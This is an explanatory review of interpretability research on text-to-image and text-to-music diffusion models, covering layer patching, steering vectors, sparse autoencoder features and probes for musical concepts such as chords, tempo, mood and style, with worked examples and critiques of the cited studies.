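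For music, Staniszewski and colleagues tested three generators of different designs: AudioLDM 2, a U-Net, and the transformers Stable Audio Open and ACE-Step. They took captions from the MusicCaps dataset and used replacement rules to write a counterpart to each. The pairs covered:

- mood (happy and sad)
- tempo (slow and fast)
- vocals (female and male)
- instruments (drums, flute, guitar, maracas, trumpet and violin)
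- genres (jazz, techno and reggae)

They used up to 256 prompt pairs per concept, with eight seeds each. CLAP scored the vocals and MuQ scored everything else. The procedure can work with fewer prompts. For ACE-Step, 34 pairs per concept identified the same two layers as the full set, but even this smaller set requires 70,720 clips and about 33 hours on a powerful GPU.

In every generator, a few layers had most of the impact, averaged over the concepts:

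| Generator | Cross-attention layers | Layers selected | Highest average impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step | 24 | 7 and 8 | 0.49 (layer 8), 0.29 (layer 7) |
| Stable Audio Open | 24 | 12 to 14 | 0.51 (layer 13), 0.22 (layer 12) |
| AudioLDM 2 | 64 | 45 to 51 | 0.36 (layer 51), 0.33 (layer 45) |

The selection is clearest in ACE-Step, where only layers 7 and 8 pass at any threshold from 0.10 to 0.20. In AudioLDM 2, only layers 45, 46 and 51 pass the threshold of 0.10, but the researchers treat the whole band from 45 to 51 as selected, so "seven layers of 64" overstates how many they found important.

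Staniszewski and colleagues call these layers a semantic bottleneck, shared by mood, tempo, voices, instruments and genres. They say that in image generators, by contrast, the layers differ by type of concept.

### Are music models really different from image models?

The contrast is weaker than it seems. Style shares a location with facts in SDXL and with objects in Stable Diffusion 2.1. One of the three music models also uses a U-Net, so the change from U-Nets to transformers can't fully explain the contrast.

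The choice of concepts may matter more. Style, objects and facts are very different things to ask for in a picture, whereas mood, tempo and genre all describe a whole music clip, and even an instrument often plays throughout. An image study restricted to style, mood and lighting might find that they share layers too.

The prompt pairs for different concepts also overlap. "Upbeat" is one of the words that mark a caption as happy, while "lively" and "energetic" mark one as fast. The rules for turning jazz into opera also replace "band" with "choir", which changes the performers along with the genre. If these pairs partly change the same things, their effects will tend to appear in the same layers.

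The music study inserted a concept at one layer, which finds layers that can introduce it on their own, whereas the image studies on style from 2024 and 2025 withheld a concept from a few layers, which finds layers the model needs to produce it. If either of two distant layers could make a picture look like a Rembrandt, inserting his name at one layer at a time would identify both, but withholding it from one at a time would identify neither. Staniszewski and colleagues also averaged the impacts over all concepts before applying the threshold, so their procedure produces one set of layers for all concepts. They report that the maps for individual concepts show the same concentration, which makes it unlikely that averaging created the pattern.

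Nobody has yet run the same test on image and music generators with comparable concepts. Until someone does, it seems safer to say that text has its main effect in a few layers of these music models than that music models organise concepts differently from image models.

### Building a steering vector from averages

Patching can only swap one prompt for another. To make a song slightly sadder, researchers use steering. The simplest recipe for the steering vector takes the average difference between two sets of runs. Staniszewski and colleagues combined 50 base descriptions, such as "a jazz piece", with "happy song" and "sad song". For each pair $i$, they averaged a cross-attention layer's outputs over all time slices, which gives $\bar{h}^{\,i}_{\text{happy}}$ and $\bar{h}^{\,i}_{\text{sad}}$, and then computed

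$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar{h}^{\,i}_{\text{happy}} - \bar{h}^{\,i}_{\text{sad}}\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the music happier and a negative one makes it sadder. The researchers computed a separate vector for each denoising step.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions and three pairs give the differences (0.5, 0.2), (0.3, −0.3) and (0.4, 0.1). Their average is (0.4, 0). The first dimension is consistently higher in the happy runs, while the differences in the second vary with the piece of music and cancel out.

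Anything else that consistently separates the two sets of runs will remain in the vector. If ACE-Step makes its happy songs faster, the happiness vector will also raise the tempo, and averaging over more prompts won't fix that.

### Steering inside and outside the selected layers

If the selected layers control the concepts, steering them should work well, and steering all the others should do little. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this for piano, tempo, mood and female vocals. To measure how well steering added the concept without changing the rest of the clip, they gradually increased $\alpha$, plotted the gain in similarity to the concept against how well the clip preserved the original sound, and took the area under the curve. A score of zero means no overall gain. The scores in the table use MuQ to measure similarity and are best compared within a row.

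| Generator | Concept | All layers | Selected layers | All other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | average of four | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |
| AudioLDM 2 | mood | −0.066 | 0.089 | −0.130 |
| Stable Audio Open | average of four | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Stable Audio Open | mood | 0.074 | 0.119 | 0.034 |
| ACE-Step | average of four | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| ACE-Step | mood | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.036 |

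Steering only the selected layers gave the best score in every row. The difference was large for piano in ACE-Step, where steering the selected layers scored 0.141 and steering the others scored −0.008. This is good evidence that a request for a piano takes effect in layers 7 and 8.

For mood, however, steering the other 22 layers of ACE-Step towards happier music worked almost as well as steering layers 7 and 8. The gap was even smaller in CLAP scores (0.046 for layers 7 and 8, 0.044 for the others), and steering all layers scored slightly higher (0.049). Steering outside the selected layers also changed tempo, but scored about half as high as steering within them. Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that the remaining layers can't introduce a concept on their own, which fits the results for piano but not for mood in ACE-Step.

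In a larger benchmark on ACE-Step, which covered nine concepts and steered each in both directions, restricting the steering to layers 7 and 8 raised the average score from 0.075 to 0.104. Vectors built from sparse autoencoder features scored 0.118. Switching to a different prompt partway through denoising, one of the alternatives to steering that were tested, scored 0.084. Restricting the layers roughly doubled the score for piano and violin but barely changed the score for mood, which went from 0.046 to 0.049.

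The layers where mood is easiest to detect are evidently not the best places to change it. AUSteer, another steering method, selects the dimensions that differ most consistently between happy and sad runs, wherever they are in the network. It took 59% of them from layer 14 and only 12% from layers 7 and 8, yet it worked about twice as well when restricted to layers 7 and 8 (0.053 instead of 0.026).

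### How far to trust the scores for mood

In the listening study, 32 people gave 1,279 ratings of clips steered for piano, female vocals or tempo, but they rated none steered for mood. Steering the selected layers with average differences got the highest mean rating, 3.32 out of 5, for adding the concept while keeping the clip natural. In direct comparisons, it beat steering all layers 47% of the time, lost 15% of the time and otherwise tied. People can therefore hear the benefit of choosing the layers for those three concepts, but the results for mood come entirely from software.

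The benchmark also measures mood rather loosely, using only the phrase "a cheerful track". A clip steered towards sadness scores higher the less it matches that phrase, so an angry track could score as high as a sad one.

As a check, the researchers compared the mood scores with the spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound weighted by loudness, which is higher for brighter timbres. The two had a correlation of 0.998 when averaged over clips at each steering strength. This isn't conclusive, because any two quantities that rise steadily with the steering strength will correlate strongly. The check shows that the steered clips sounded brighter as they became more "cheerful", but not whether the chords or the mode changed, or whether a listener would call the result happy.

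### Steering MusicGen towards a genre

Steering of music generators started with autoregressive models. Joe, Harshith and colleagues (2025), in *Genre Controlled Music Generation via Activation Steering*, changed the genre of music from the smallest MusicGen model. They ran recordings of rock, classical, electronic music and jazz through it, 900 ten-second clips per genre, and trained linear probes to recognise the genre from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They then used a probe's weights as the steering vector $r$:

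$$h \leftarrow \frac{h + \alpha r}{1 + \alpha}$$

The division keeps the activations from growing as the steering gets stronger. A probe's weights reflect whatever helps it tell the genres apart, while an average difference is largest wherever the activations differ most. The researchers applied the vector at the layer where the genre was easiest to read, but the AUSteer result suggests that this might not be the most effective place.

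They compared steering with an ordinary text prompt for the new genre. The table shows how each changed the CLAP score for that genre.

| Change of genre | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 |

Steering did better each time, but for electronic to jazz, both methods made the music less like jazz, as measured by CLAP. The 24 listeners still preferred the steered version, with musicians choosing it 79% of the time and other listeners 70%. These results are compatible because the listeners had to choose the better blend of the two genres, and could prefer one clip even if neither sounded much like jazz. The comparison also gave steering an advantage, because a prompt such as "Smooth jazz with a saxophone solo and calm piano" doesn't mention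 electronic music, so there was little reason to expect a blend from it.

Joe and colleagues took the idea of using probes from SMITIN (Koo and colleagues, 2025), which reads MusicGen's attention outputs and steers them to add an instrument. They also describe a patching study by Facchiano and colleagues (2025) that steered measurable properties such as tempo. MusicRFM (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds its steering directions with recursive feature machines, which also use labelled examples to learn which directions in the activations matter.

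### What happens after the concept enters

Staniszewski and colleagues examined only the cross-attention layers, because these are where the text reaches the audio. They left the self-attention and feed-forward layers for later work, though much of the conversion of concepts into music probably happens there. The steering vector for "fast", for example, adds the same numbers to every time slice, and later layers have to turn that uniform change into a new spacing of beats. They also have to turn the vector for "sad" into a minor chord at one moment and a falling melody at another.

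The image experiments have the same limit. Withholding van Gogh's name from 12 blocks of PixArt-α removes his style, but it doesn't show which block produces the curved brushstrokes or which produces the yellow. To find out, researchers would have to patch the layers after the text enters the model and measure the brushstrokes, chords or tempo directly, rather than the output's similarity to the word.

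## Breaking an image model's activations into features

Patching, probing and steering all start from a concept the researcher chose. Comparing "happy" with "sad" prompts can show where a model handles that contrast, but not whether it represents sadness separately. The model might have one direction that covers fog, grey skies and sadness, and none for sadness alone. Fixed lists of concepts, such as the one Park and colleagues used to score attention heads, have the same limitation.

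A sparse autoencoder first learns a dictionary of directions that recur in the activations, and researchers then try to work out what each direction means.

### Why single units aren't enough

Researchers can inspect a layer's units one by one, as Goh and colleagues did with CLIP, but a unit often responds to several unrelated things. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) explains this by superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own unit.

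In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. There are at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ directions of length 1 whose dot products with one another don't exceed $\epsilon$. For $d = 1{,}280$, the width of the layers that Surkov and colleagues studied, and $\epsilon = 0.3$, that makes about 1.8 million directions. Because these directions aren't exactly perpendicular, the features they represent interfere with one another when too many are active at once. Representing features this way therefore suits those that rarely occur together, and a single patch of a picture should need only a few.

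### The autoencoder and how it learns

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use a common version. For the activation $h$ at one position in the picture, the encoder computes a code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b))\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

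Here $W_{\text{enc}}$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b$ are learned. $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score, ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK sets all but the $k$ highest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so $\hat{h}$ is $b$ plus a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions. In this study, $h$ has 1,280 numbers, the dictionary has 5,120 features, and $k$ is 10 or 20.

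Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Because the autoencoder can use only a few directions at each position, it does best by learning directions that recur across many pictures. The loss doesn't require those directions to match human concepts.

Some features stop activating during training. To revive these "dead" features, Tinaz and colleagues add a second term to the loss that trains them to predict the active features' reconstruction error, $e = h - \hat{h}$. The total loss is $L_{\text{rec}} + \alpha\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$, where $\hat{e}$ is the predicted error and $\alpha = 1/32$.

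### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (3.4,\ 1.2)$, with $b = 0$, $k = 2$ and a dictionary of four features. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the encoder score each feature by the dot product of $h$ with the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Kept in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1.2 | 0 |
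| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.4 | 0 |

ReLU removes feature 4, and TopK removes feature 3. The decoder then computes

$$3.0\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 2.0\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (1.8,\ 2.4) + (1.6,\ -1.2) = (3.4,\ 1.2)$$

The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is zero. With $k = 1$, only feature 1 would remain, and the loss would be $1.6^2 + 1.2^2 = 4$.

If feature 1 is usually active on thick brushstrokes and feature 2 on night skies, this patch probably shows a night sky in thick brushstrokes. You can't tell that from either number in $h$ alone, because both features contribute to each. Subtracting $2.0\,(0.8,\ -0.6)$ from $h$ would remove the night sky and leave the brushstrokes.

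Real reconstructions are much less accurate. The autoencoders in *Emergence and Evolution* explain between 36% and 78% of the variance in the activations. A faint mood could easily be in the part they leave out.

### Choices that affect what a study finds

Later studies applied the method to diffusion transformers. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) used FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, which can both produce a picture in one step.

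| Study | Activations | Features in the dictionary | How researchers interpret them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | updates from four U-Net blocks | 5,120 | captions by GPT-4o |
| Tinaz and colleagues | updates from three U-Net blocks | 5,120 | overlap with object masks |
| Shabalin and colleagues | residual stream, mainly layer 18 | up to 64,000 | captions by Gemini |
| Xu and colleagues | residual stream, five layers | 18,432 | similarity between image patches and text |

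An update is a block's output minus its input, so its features describe what that block contributes. The residual stream also contains everything that earlier layers have added, which makes it harder to tell where a style came from.

The denoising step also matters. Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders on one-step generation and found that the features still worked in ordinary SDXL with 25 steps. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of denoising. This adapts the dictionary to each stage, but feature 500 at the beginning need not correspond to feature 500 in the middle.

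A larger dictionary or a higher $k$ improves the reconstruction. It can also make the features harder to interpret, for example if one feature for paintings splits into separate features for skies in oil and faces in watercolour.

The way a study labels features limits which concepts it can find. Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used software to outline the objects in them. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's outlined area with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. This method scales well and avoids captions invented by a language model. But a mood has no outline, so a feature for melancholy could at best be named after the objects it tends to cover.

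Researchers strengthen or weaken a feature during generation by adding or subtracting a multiple of its direction, which is called steering. They usually change the activation directly, because passing an edited code through the decoder would also introduce the reconstruction error. Classifier-free guidance complicates steering because it amplifies the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. In SDXL, adding a tiger-texture feature to both predictions had no visible effect. Surkov and colleagues got the best results by adding the feature to the prediction with the prompt and subtracting it from the prediction without it.

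### SDXL Turbo: composition, detail and style blocks

*One-Step is Enough* studied SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps to generate an image. The researchers switched off each of its 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and chose the four with the largest effect on the picture. They then trained a separate autoencoder on each chosen block's activations from 1.5 million prompts.

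The features suggested that the blocks have different roles. One block early in the network controls composition, a later one adds local detail, and the next adds colour, texture and style. The role of the fourth block, in the middle of the U-Net, remained unclear.

To test these roles, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They ranked the features by how much each one's share of the total activation differed between the two objects, then transferred the highest-ranked features from one picture to the other. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from the style block. Transferring features worked better than transferring individual units or whole activations for every type of edit except deleting an object.

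Composition features were rarely selected, although changing them by hand had large effects. The paired design may explain this, because two pictures made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt tend to have the same composition, which leaves little to transfer.

An abstract word in a prompt can correspond to several concrete features. In one example, the prompt asked for a cinematic shot of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Strongly active features in the composition block matched phrases such as "wearing a tuxedo". The nine most active features in the style block included light and shadow, a shift between blue and orange, animal hair and glowing lights in the background. Surkov and colleagues think the light and shadow features probably relate to "cinematic", but none of the nine appears to represent the whole concept.

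### FLUX: an anime feature that needs a cartoon

When Shabalin and colleagues trained autoencoders on FLUX's raw activations, more than 99% of the features were dead, even though the autoencoders explained over 60% of the variance. A few dozen directions accounted for most of the variance, so an autoencoder could reduce its loss by reconstructing only those. Rescaling the activations to give every direction the same variance brought the share of dead features below 30%.

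To measure interpretability, an AI model described what a feature's most strongly activating images had in common, then used that description to judge whether other images belonged to the feature. The sparse autoencoder's features did better on this test than individual units. A dictionary made of actual activations did about as well as the autoencoder. Each activation was added because the existing entries reconstructed it badly. On inspection, this dictionary's entries mostly captured colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features more often captured objects such as hats and faces. The training method can therefore affect whether a dictionary seems to contain objects or visual qualities.

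Shabalin and colleagues also found a feature for anime style. Adding it changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". The feature could apparently adjust a cartoon's drawing style but not turn an ordinary picture of a person into anime. Similarly, a feature that is active on Rembrandt's paintings might not change a photograph of a cow. Testing a style feature only on prompts that already suggest the style would make it look more general than it is.

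### When composition, style and texture settle

A diffusion model could in principle determine a picture's style at any point during denoising. Tinaz and colleagues looked for that point in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 denoising steps.

They first predicted where objects would appear. They used the labelled features at each position to make a rough map of the coming picture, then compared it with outlines of the objects in the finished one. During the first step, when the model's estimate of the final picture still showed nothing recognisable, maps from the middle of the U-Net already had an IoU of about 0.26. This was still a rough match. For comparison, marking the whole picture scored about 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' test on different images. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of denoising.

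The researchers also tried to change the layout, because predicting it well doesn't prove that it is fixed. They divided the process into early (the first 40%), middle (the next 40%) and final (the last 20%) stages. To move an object into one quarter of the picture, they added its features there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change the style, they added a single feature for cartoons, paintings or scenes of sea and sand at every position.

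| Stage | Object in the intended quarter | Closer to the added concept | Average CLIP gain | Overall change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

Chance is 25% for the object's position. The last column uses LPIPS, which is higher the more different two pictures look, and like the two columns before it describes the style experiment. (The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style; these are the ones in its table.)

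Early in generation, a feature can move an object, but adding a style feature produces a different scene without the style. In the middle stage, adding one makes the picture look more like a cartoon without moving the objects. At the end, it changes only fine texture. Surkov and colleagues observe a similar order across the blocks of SDXL Turbo, with composition first and style last.

The evidence is stronger for composition than for style. A style edit counted as a success if the CLIP score rose at all, which random changes could achieve about half the time, so the success rates of 69% and 78% are less impressive than they look. The early and final style features may also have been poor matches. The researchers chose the middle-stage features by inspecting images, but chose the others by how closely their object labels matched those of the middle-stage features. An early feature with labels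 similar to the cartoon feature's may not represent cartoons, so its failure wouldn't prove that style can't be set early.

The stages differ in more than timing. The final stage is half as long as the others, and the strength setting for moving objects was 4,000 in the early stage but 400 in the middle. The lower setting could explain part of the drop from 80% to 35%, although the middle-stage edits were already strong enough to distort some pictures.

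Tinaz and colleagues didn't test a mood, but the best time to change one probably depends on how the generator conveys it. If "melancholy" mainly mutes a picture's colours, the middle steps may be best. If it adds an empty bench or a lone figure, those are part of the composition and would have to appear earlier.

### Finding a feature with a text query

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders, covering two generators, five layers, three types of autoencoder and five ways of preparing the activations. They found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well but have very few usable features. One autoencoder for Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance, yet only 1.5% of its features had been active recently in training. Only one of 184 sampled features was active in at least 64 of 1,000 pictures, the minimum for inspecting a feature properly. As in FLUX, the loss alone doesn't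 show whether the dictionary is good. Starting $b$ at the average activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every comparison.

*D-Scope* also offers a way to find a feature for a written request without captioning the whole dictionary. For each feature, the researchers take the 64 images that activate it most, cut out the patch with the strongest response and encode the patches with SigLIP 2, a pair of image and text encoders similar to CLIP. The average, weighted by activation, gives the feature a vector $v_i$. A request such as "red dress" becomes

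$$r = \frac{t(\text{"red dress"}) - t(\text{"dress"})}{\lVert t(\text{"red dress"}) - t(\text{"dress"}) \rVert}$$

where $t$ is the text embedding. The method selects the feature whose $v_i$ has the highest dot product with $r$. Subtracting "dress" matters because the request might otherwise lead to a feature for dresses of any colour. During generation, the researchers add the selected feature's direction inside the outline of the dress.

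*D-Scope* tests this on 1,000 cases: 100 changes, each in ten contexts. The changes cover colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance (such as curly hair) and local state or geometry (such as an open umbrella). For comparison, the paper builds a reference direction by generating the target picture from a full description and subtracting the original picture's activations from the target's. The reference therefore uses the target picture, while *D-Scope*'s own method uses only the request.

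With the best dictionary, a single feature produced 86% of the reference's gain in similarity to the request on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model, SANA, also reached 86% with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries. The average over the 15 dictionaries tested on each generator ranged from 69% to 82%. Changes of colour and texture were easier than changes of state or geometry.

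These percentages describe the best case, because the researchers tried ten strengths for every picture and kept the one with the highest score. The reference had the same advantage, but the researchers used SigLIP 2 both to select the feature and to score the result, so the test is partly circular, as in Heydari's music study.

None of the 1,000 cases includes a request for a mood, and the method may not suit moods. The patches that represent a feature are only about an eighth as wide as a SANA-Sprint picture. A patch that size can show red cloth or wood grain, but a patch for "melancholy" might show only fog.

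### Removing ten styles

Xu and colleagues tested style separately, by trying to suppress it. They chose ten styles that their classifiers recognised reliably. For each style, they picked the feature whose share of total activation rose most when the prompt named that style. They then reversed the feature wherever it was strongly active and measured how often the classifier no longer recognised the style.

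| Style | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil Drawing | 100% | 87.5% |
| Van Gogh | 100% | 52.5% |
| Mosaic | 100% | 32.5% |
| Ukiyo-e | 75% | 2.5% |
| Blossom Season | 70% | 10% |
| Watercolor | 67.5% | 50% |
| Comic Etch | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Pop Art | 5% | 92.5% |
| Red Blue Ink | 5% | 0% |
| Neon Lines | 2.5% | 90% |

The average was 53.8% for SANA-Sprint and 44.0% for Nitro-1-PixArt, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when the researchers applied the intervention for a different style, so changing the right feature clearly matters. These averages come from the best dictionaries among those that preserved other styles and objects well, though the researchers chose the dictionaries on the same data.

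For several styles, the two generators gave nearly opposite results. One feature was enough to suppress ukiyo-e, a style of Japanese print, in most SANA-Sprint pictures but in almost none from Nitro-1-PixArt, and the reverse was true of Pop Art and Neon Lines. Where suppression fails, the style may be spread over several features, or the method may have picked the wrong one. Some pictures in which the classifier no longer detected the style still had visible brushwork or mosaic structure. The 100% for van Gogh in SANA-Sprint therefore means that the classifier did not detect his style in any of the 40 pictures, though traces of it may remain.

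### Features in the text encoder

In *Concept Steerers* (2025), Kim and Ghadiyaram applied sparse autoencoders to the text encoders of SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 Dev and used the resulting features to steer photographic and artistic style, among other things. Changing a feature in the text encoder changes the prompt's vectors before they reach the image network.

The text encoder is a natural place to look for abstract concepts, because words such as "gloomy" and "melancholy" may share a feature even when the pictures they produce don't. But as Shabalin and colleagues point out, changing the encoder's features affects the conditioning and not the generation process, so these features are less likely to reveal the concepts that the image network uses. A "Baroque" feature in the encoder could reliably change the picture without showing whether the image network handles Baroque as one style or as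 a combination of dark backgrounds, drapery and gold.

### How many of the features are abstract?

None of these studies counted how many of its features represent a style or mood, but their examples give some idea. Surkov and colleagues list captions for the first ten and last ten features in the dictionary for SDXL Turbo's composition block. The order has no meaning, so these amount to a random sample. Most of the captions name objects, clothing, materials or interiors, including sneakers, brooches and yarn. "Modern minimalist interior design" comes closest to a style, and none of the captions names a mood or an art movement. However, a composition block is an unlikely place to find either, and the automatic captions for the style block were too poor to use.

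The other clear examples of style are the anime feature in FLUX, the cartoon and painting features in Stable Diffusion, and the features used to suppress styles in SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. Most of these concern a medium or technique, such as pencil or watercolour. Van Gogh, Pop Art and ukiyo-e are closer to what people usually mean by an artist's style or movement, but the evidence comes from removing them. Removing a feature for swirling brushstrokes could make a van Gogh unrecognisable even if the feature didn't represent his choice of colours or subjects.

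None of the four studies demonstrates a feature for a mood. Such features may still exist, because the studies didn't test for moods and their labels are biased towards things with a location. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active almost evenly across a whole picture at every stage of denoising. They suggest that these features represent style, setting or ambience, but didn't test whether any corresponds to a particular mood.

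A feature that looks like "melancholy" because its strongest examples are rainy streets could be a rain feature. To tell the difference, a researcher could check whether it is active in a melancholy indoor portrait and inactive in a cheerful picture of children in the rain. The researcher could then add it to scenes without rain and ask people who haven't been told the purpose what mood they see. The feature would also have to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different starting point, since work on language models has found that the same data can produce different features. Finally, it would have to pass a comparison with features from a randomly initialised model.

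## Finding musical concepts inside music models

Music theory has exact definitions for properties such as tempo and whether a chord is minor, while the study of painting styles mostly lacks such definitions. Much of what makes a piece sound sad, or like techno, depends on these musical properties, so researchers first checked whether music generators represent them.

### Probing for chords and tempo

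*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (Wei, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SynTheory, a collection of synthetic clips that each isolate one musical concept. The chord clips, for example, each repeat a single chord at a fixed tempo. They cover 12 root notes (the note a chord is named after), four qualities (major, minor, augmented and diminished), 92 instruments and three orderings of the notes, for a total of 13,248 clips.

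The researchers fed four seconds of each clip into MusicGen and Jukebox, an older autoregressive generator, without a text prompt. They averaged each layer's activations over time and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 512 units. The table shows the result for the best layer. Tempo scores are the share of variance explained, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Input to the probe | Chord quality | Chord progressions | Tempo | Average of seven concepts |
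|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.997 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen, small | 0.990 | 0.942 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen, medium | 0.989 | 0.870 | 0.956 | 0.914 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.989 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| MusicGen's audio compressor | 0.879 | 0.330 | 0.947 | 0.701 |
| Handcrafted audio measurements | 0.992 | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

The tempo result is impressive because the probe was trained on the middle 70% of the tempos and tested on slower and faster ones. Scores generally rose with layer depth, then fell slightly near the last layers.

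In *Exploring the Internal Mechanisms of Music LLMs*, however, Ma and Xia (2024) found that MusicGen has difficulty representing chord quality in a form that a linear probe can separate, although adding directions for other musical concepts to the activations helped considerably.

Both results could be right, because Wei and colleagues' probe wasn't linear. Suppose a layer represents only which of the 12 notes are sounding. A linear probe gives each note a weight and scores a chord by adding the weights of its three notes. Every note belongs to three major chords and three minor ones, so the major and minor chords have the same average score, whatever the weights. No cutoff can therefore separate all the major chords from all the minor ones. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them, because it can respond to combinations of notes.

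*Do music LLMs learn symbolic concepts?* (2024) found that MusicGen and MERT, a model for analysing music, represent pitch and chord roots more strongly in deeper layers, and retain a chord's root better than its quality, such as major or minor. *Understanding and Controlling Generative Music Transformers by Probing Individual Attention Heads* (Koo, Wichern and colleagues, 2024) found that some attention heads in MusicGen are particularly good at distinguishing certain musical traits.

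The difference between major and minor matters for sad music, and later work has examined it across whole pieces. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (2026) studied a transformer that works with notes instead of audio. A linear probe distinguished major from minor chorales best around layers 8 and 9, with 82.1% accuracy (chance is 50%). It identified the exact key only later, reaching 65.5% by layer 15 (chance is 5.6%). The model seems to identify a piece as minor before it identifies the exact key.

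### Why a successful probe isn't enough

As with text encoders, a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. One reason is that the probe can learn a concept itself. Wei and colleagues also trained probes on standard audio measurements, computed without a neural network, and these did better on average than probes trained on medium or large MusicGen (bottom row of the SynTheory table). One of the measurements, the chromagram, records only how much energy falls on each of the 12 notes and has no label for "minor". A probe trained on it still identified chord quality with 99.4% accuracy, so the probe must have learned most of the distinction itself.

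Some musical concepts are easier to identify from MusicGen's layers than from the compressed audio that enters the transformer. For chord progressions, accuracy was 33% with the compressed audio and at least 87% with the best layers. However, this result shows only that the layers contain information about chord progressions.

In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) traced information through ACE-Step 1.5 by giving it the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, without the artists' names or any description of the music. Linear probes on the lyrics encoder's output identified the right artist for 34.4% of the songs and the right genre, out of five, for 76.4%. Probes on the keys and values that carry the lyrics into the audio network still identified the right artist for 29.2%.

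Accuracy was only 10% to 14% in the last layers of the audio network. The network may have turned the artist's traits into sound, stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read, or discarded them. Vohra and colleagues acknowledge that a causal test would be needed to tell which. A probe on the finished audio identified the right artist for 10.9% of the songs, compared with 44.9% for the original recordings. Some of the information therefore probably survives, though part of it could be the sung words.

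A more direct test is to change the music using what the probe has learned. *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines* (2025) did this with MusicRFM, which steers the large MusicGen model along directions learned from SynTheory clips. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) did something similar with a diffusion model, using a probe with about 125,000 weights to guide the latent towards a target melody. The results were more melodically coherent than without guidance. If steering along a direction reliably changes the chord, the model can use that direction, though it might not do so when prompted for the chord.

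### Instruments and genres in MusicGen

*Exploring the Inner Mechanisms of Large Generative Music Models* (Vélez Vásquez, Pouw and colleagues, 2024) starts from text prompts instead of recordings. The prompts named a mood, genre, instrument and tempo. The researchers studied four instruments and six genres, with 100 prompts for each.

They first used a method much like the Diffusion Lens, turning the output of every layer of the small MusicGen model directly into audio. They then used a classifier trained to recognise 527 kinds of sound to test whether the instrument or genre was recognisable. Instruments stayed about equally recognisable through most of the network and became clearer in the last four of its 24 layers. For most genres, recognisability hardly changed until it rose slightly in the final layer.

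Electronic dance music was the exception, scoring high in nearly every layer and declining towards the end. MusicGen's training data contains a lot of it, so the model may default to that genre. The researchers also heard distortion in the audio from earlier layers, which a classifier might mistake for electronic music. The final layer's activations were very different from the others, and the decoder has only learned to handle the final ones. The lens therefore provides little evidence of where MusicGen represents a genre.

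In a second experiment, the researchers used activation patching. For example, during a guitar prompt, they replaced one component's output with its average over 100 piano prompts. They tested the self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. Replacing the feed-forward output worked best, especially in the last layer, while replacing attention outputs mostly made the results worse.

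Even the best swaps were much better at removing the original concept than at adding the new one, and they also changed other properties of the sound. A swap that merely damages the audio would also make a guitar harder to recognise, so the removals are weak evidence that a component represents guitars.

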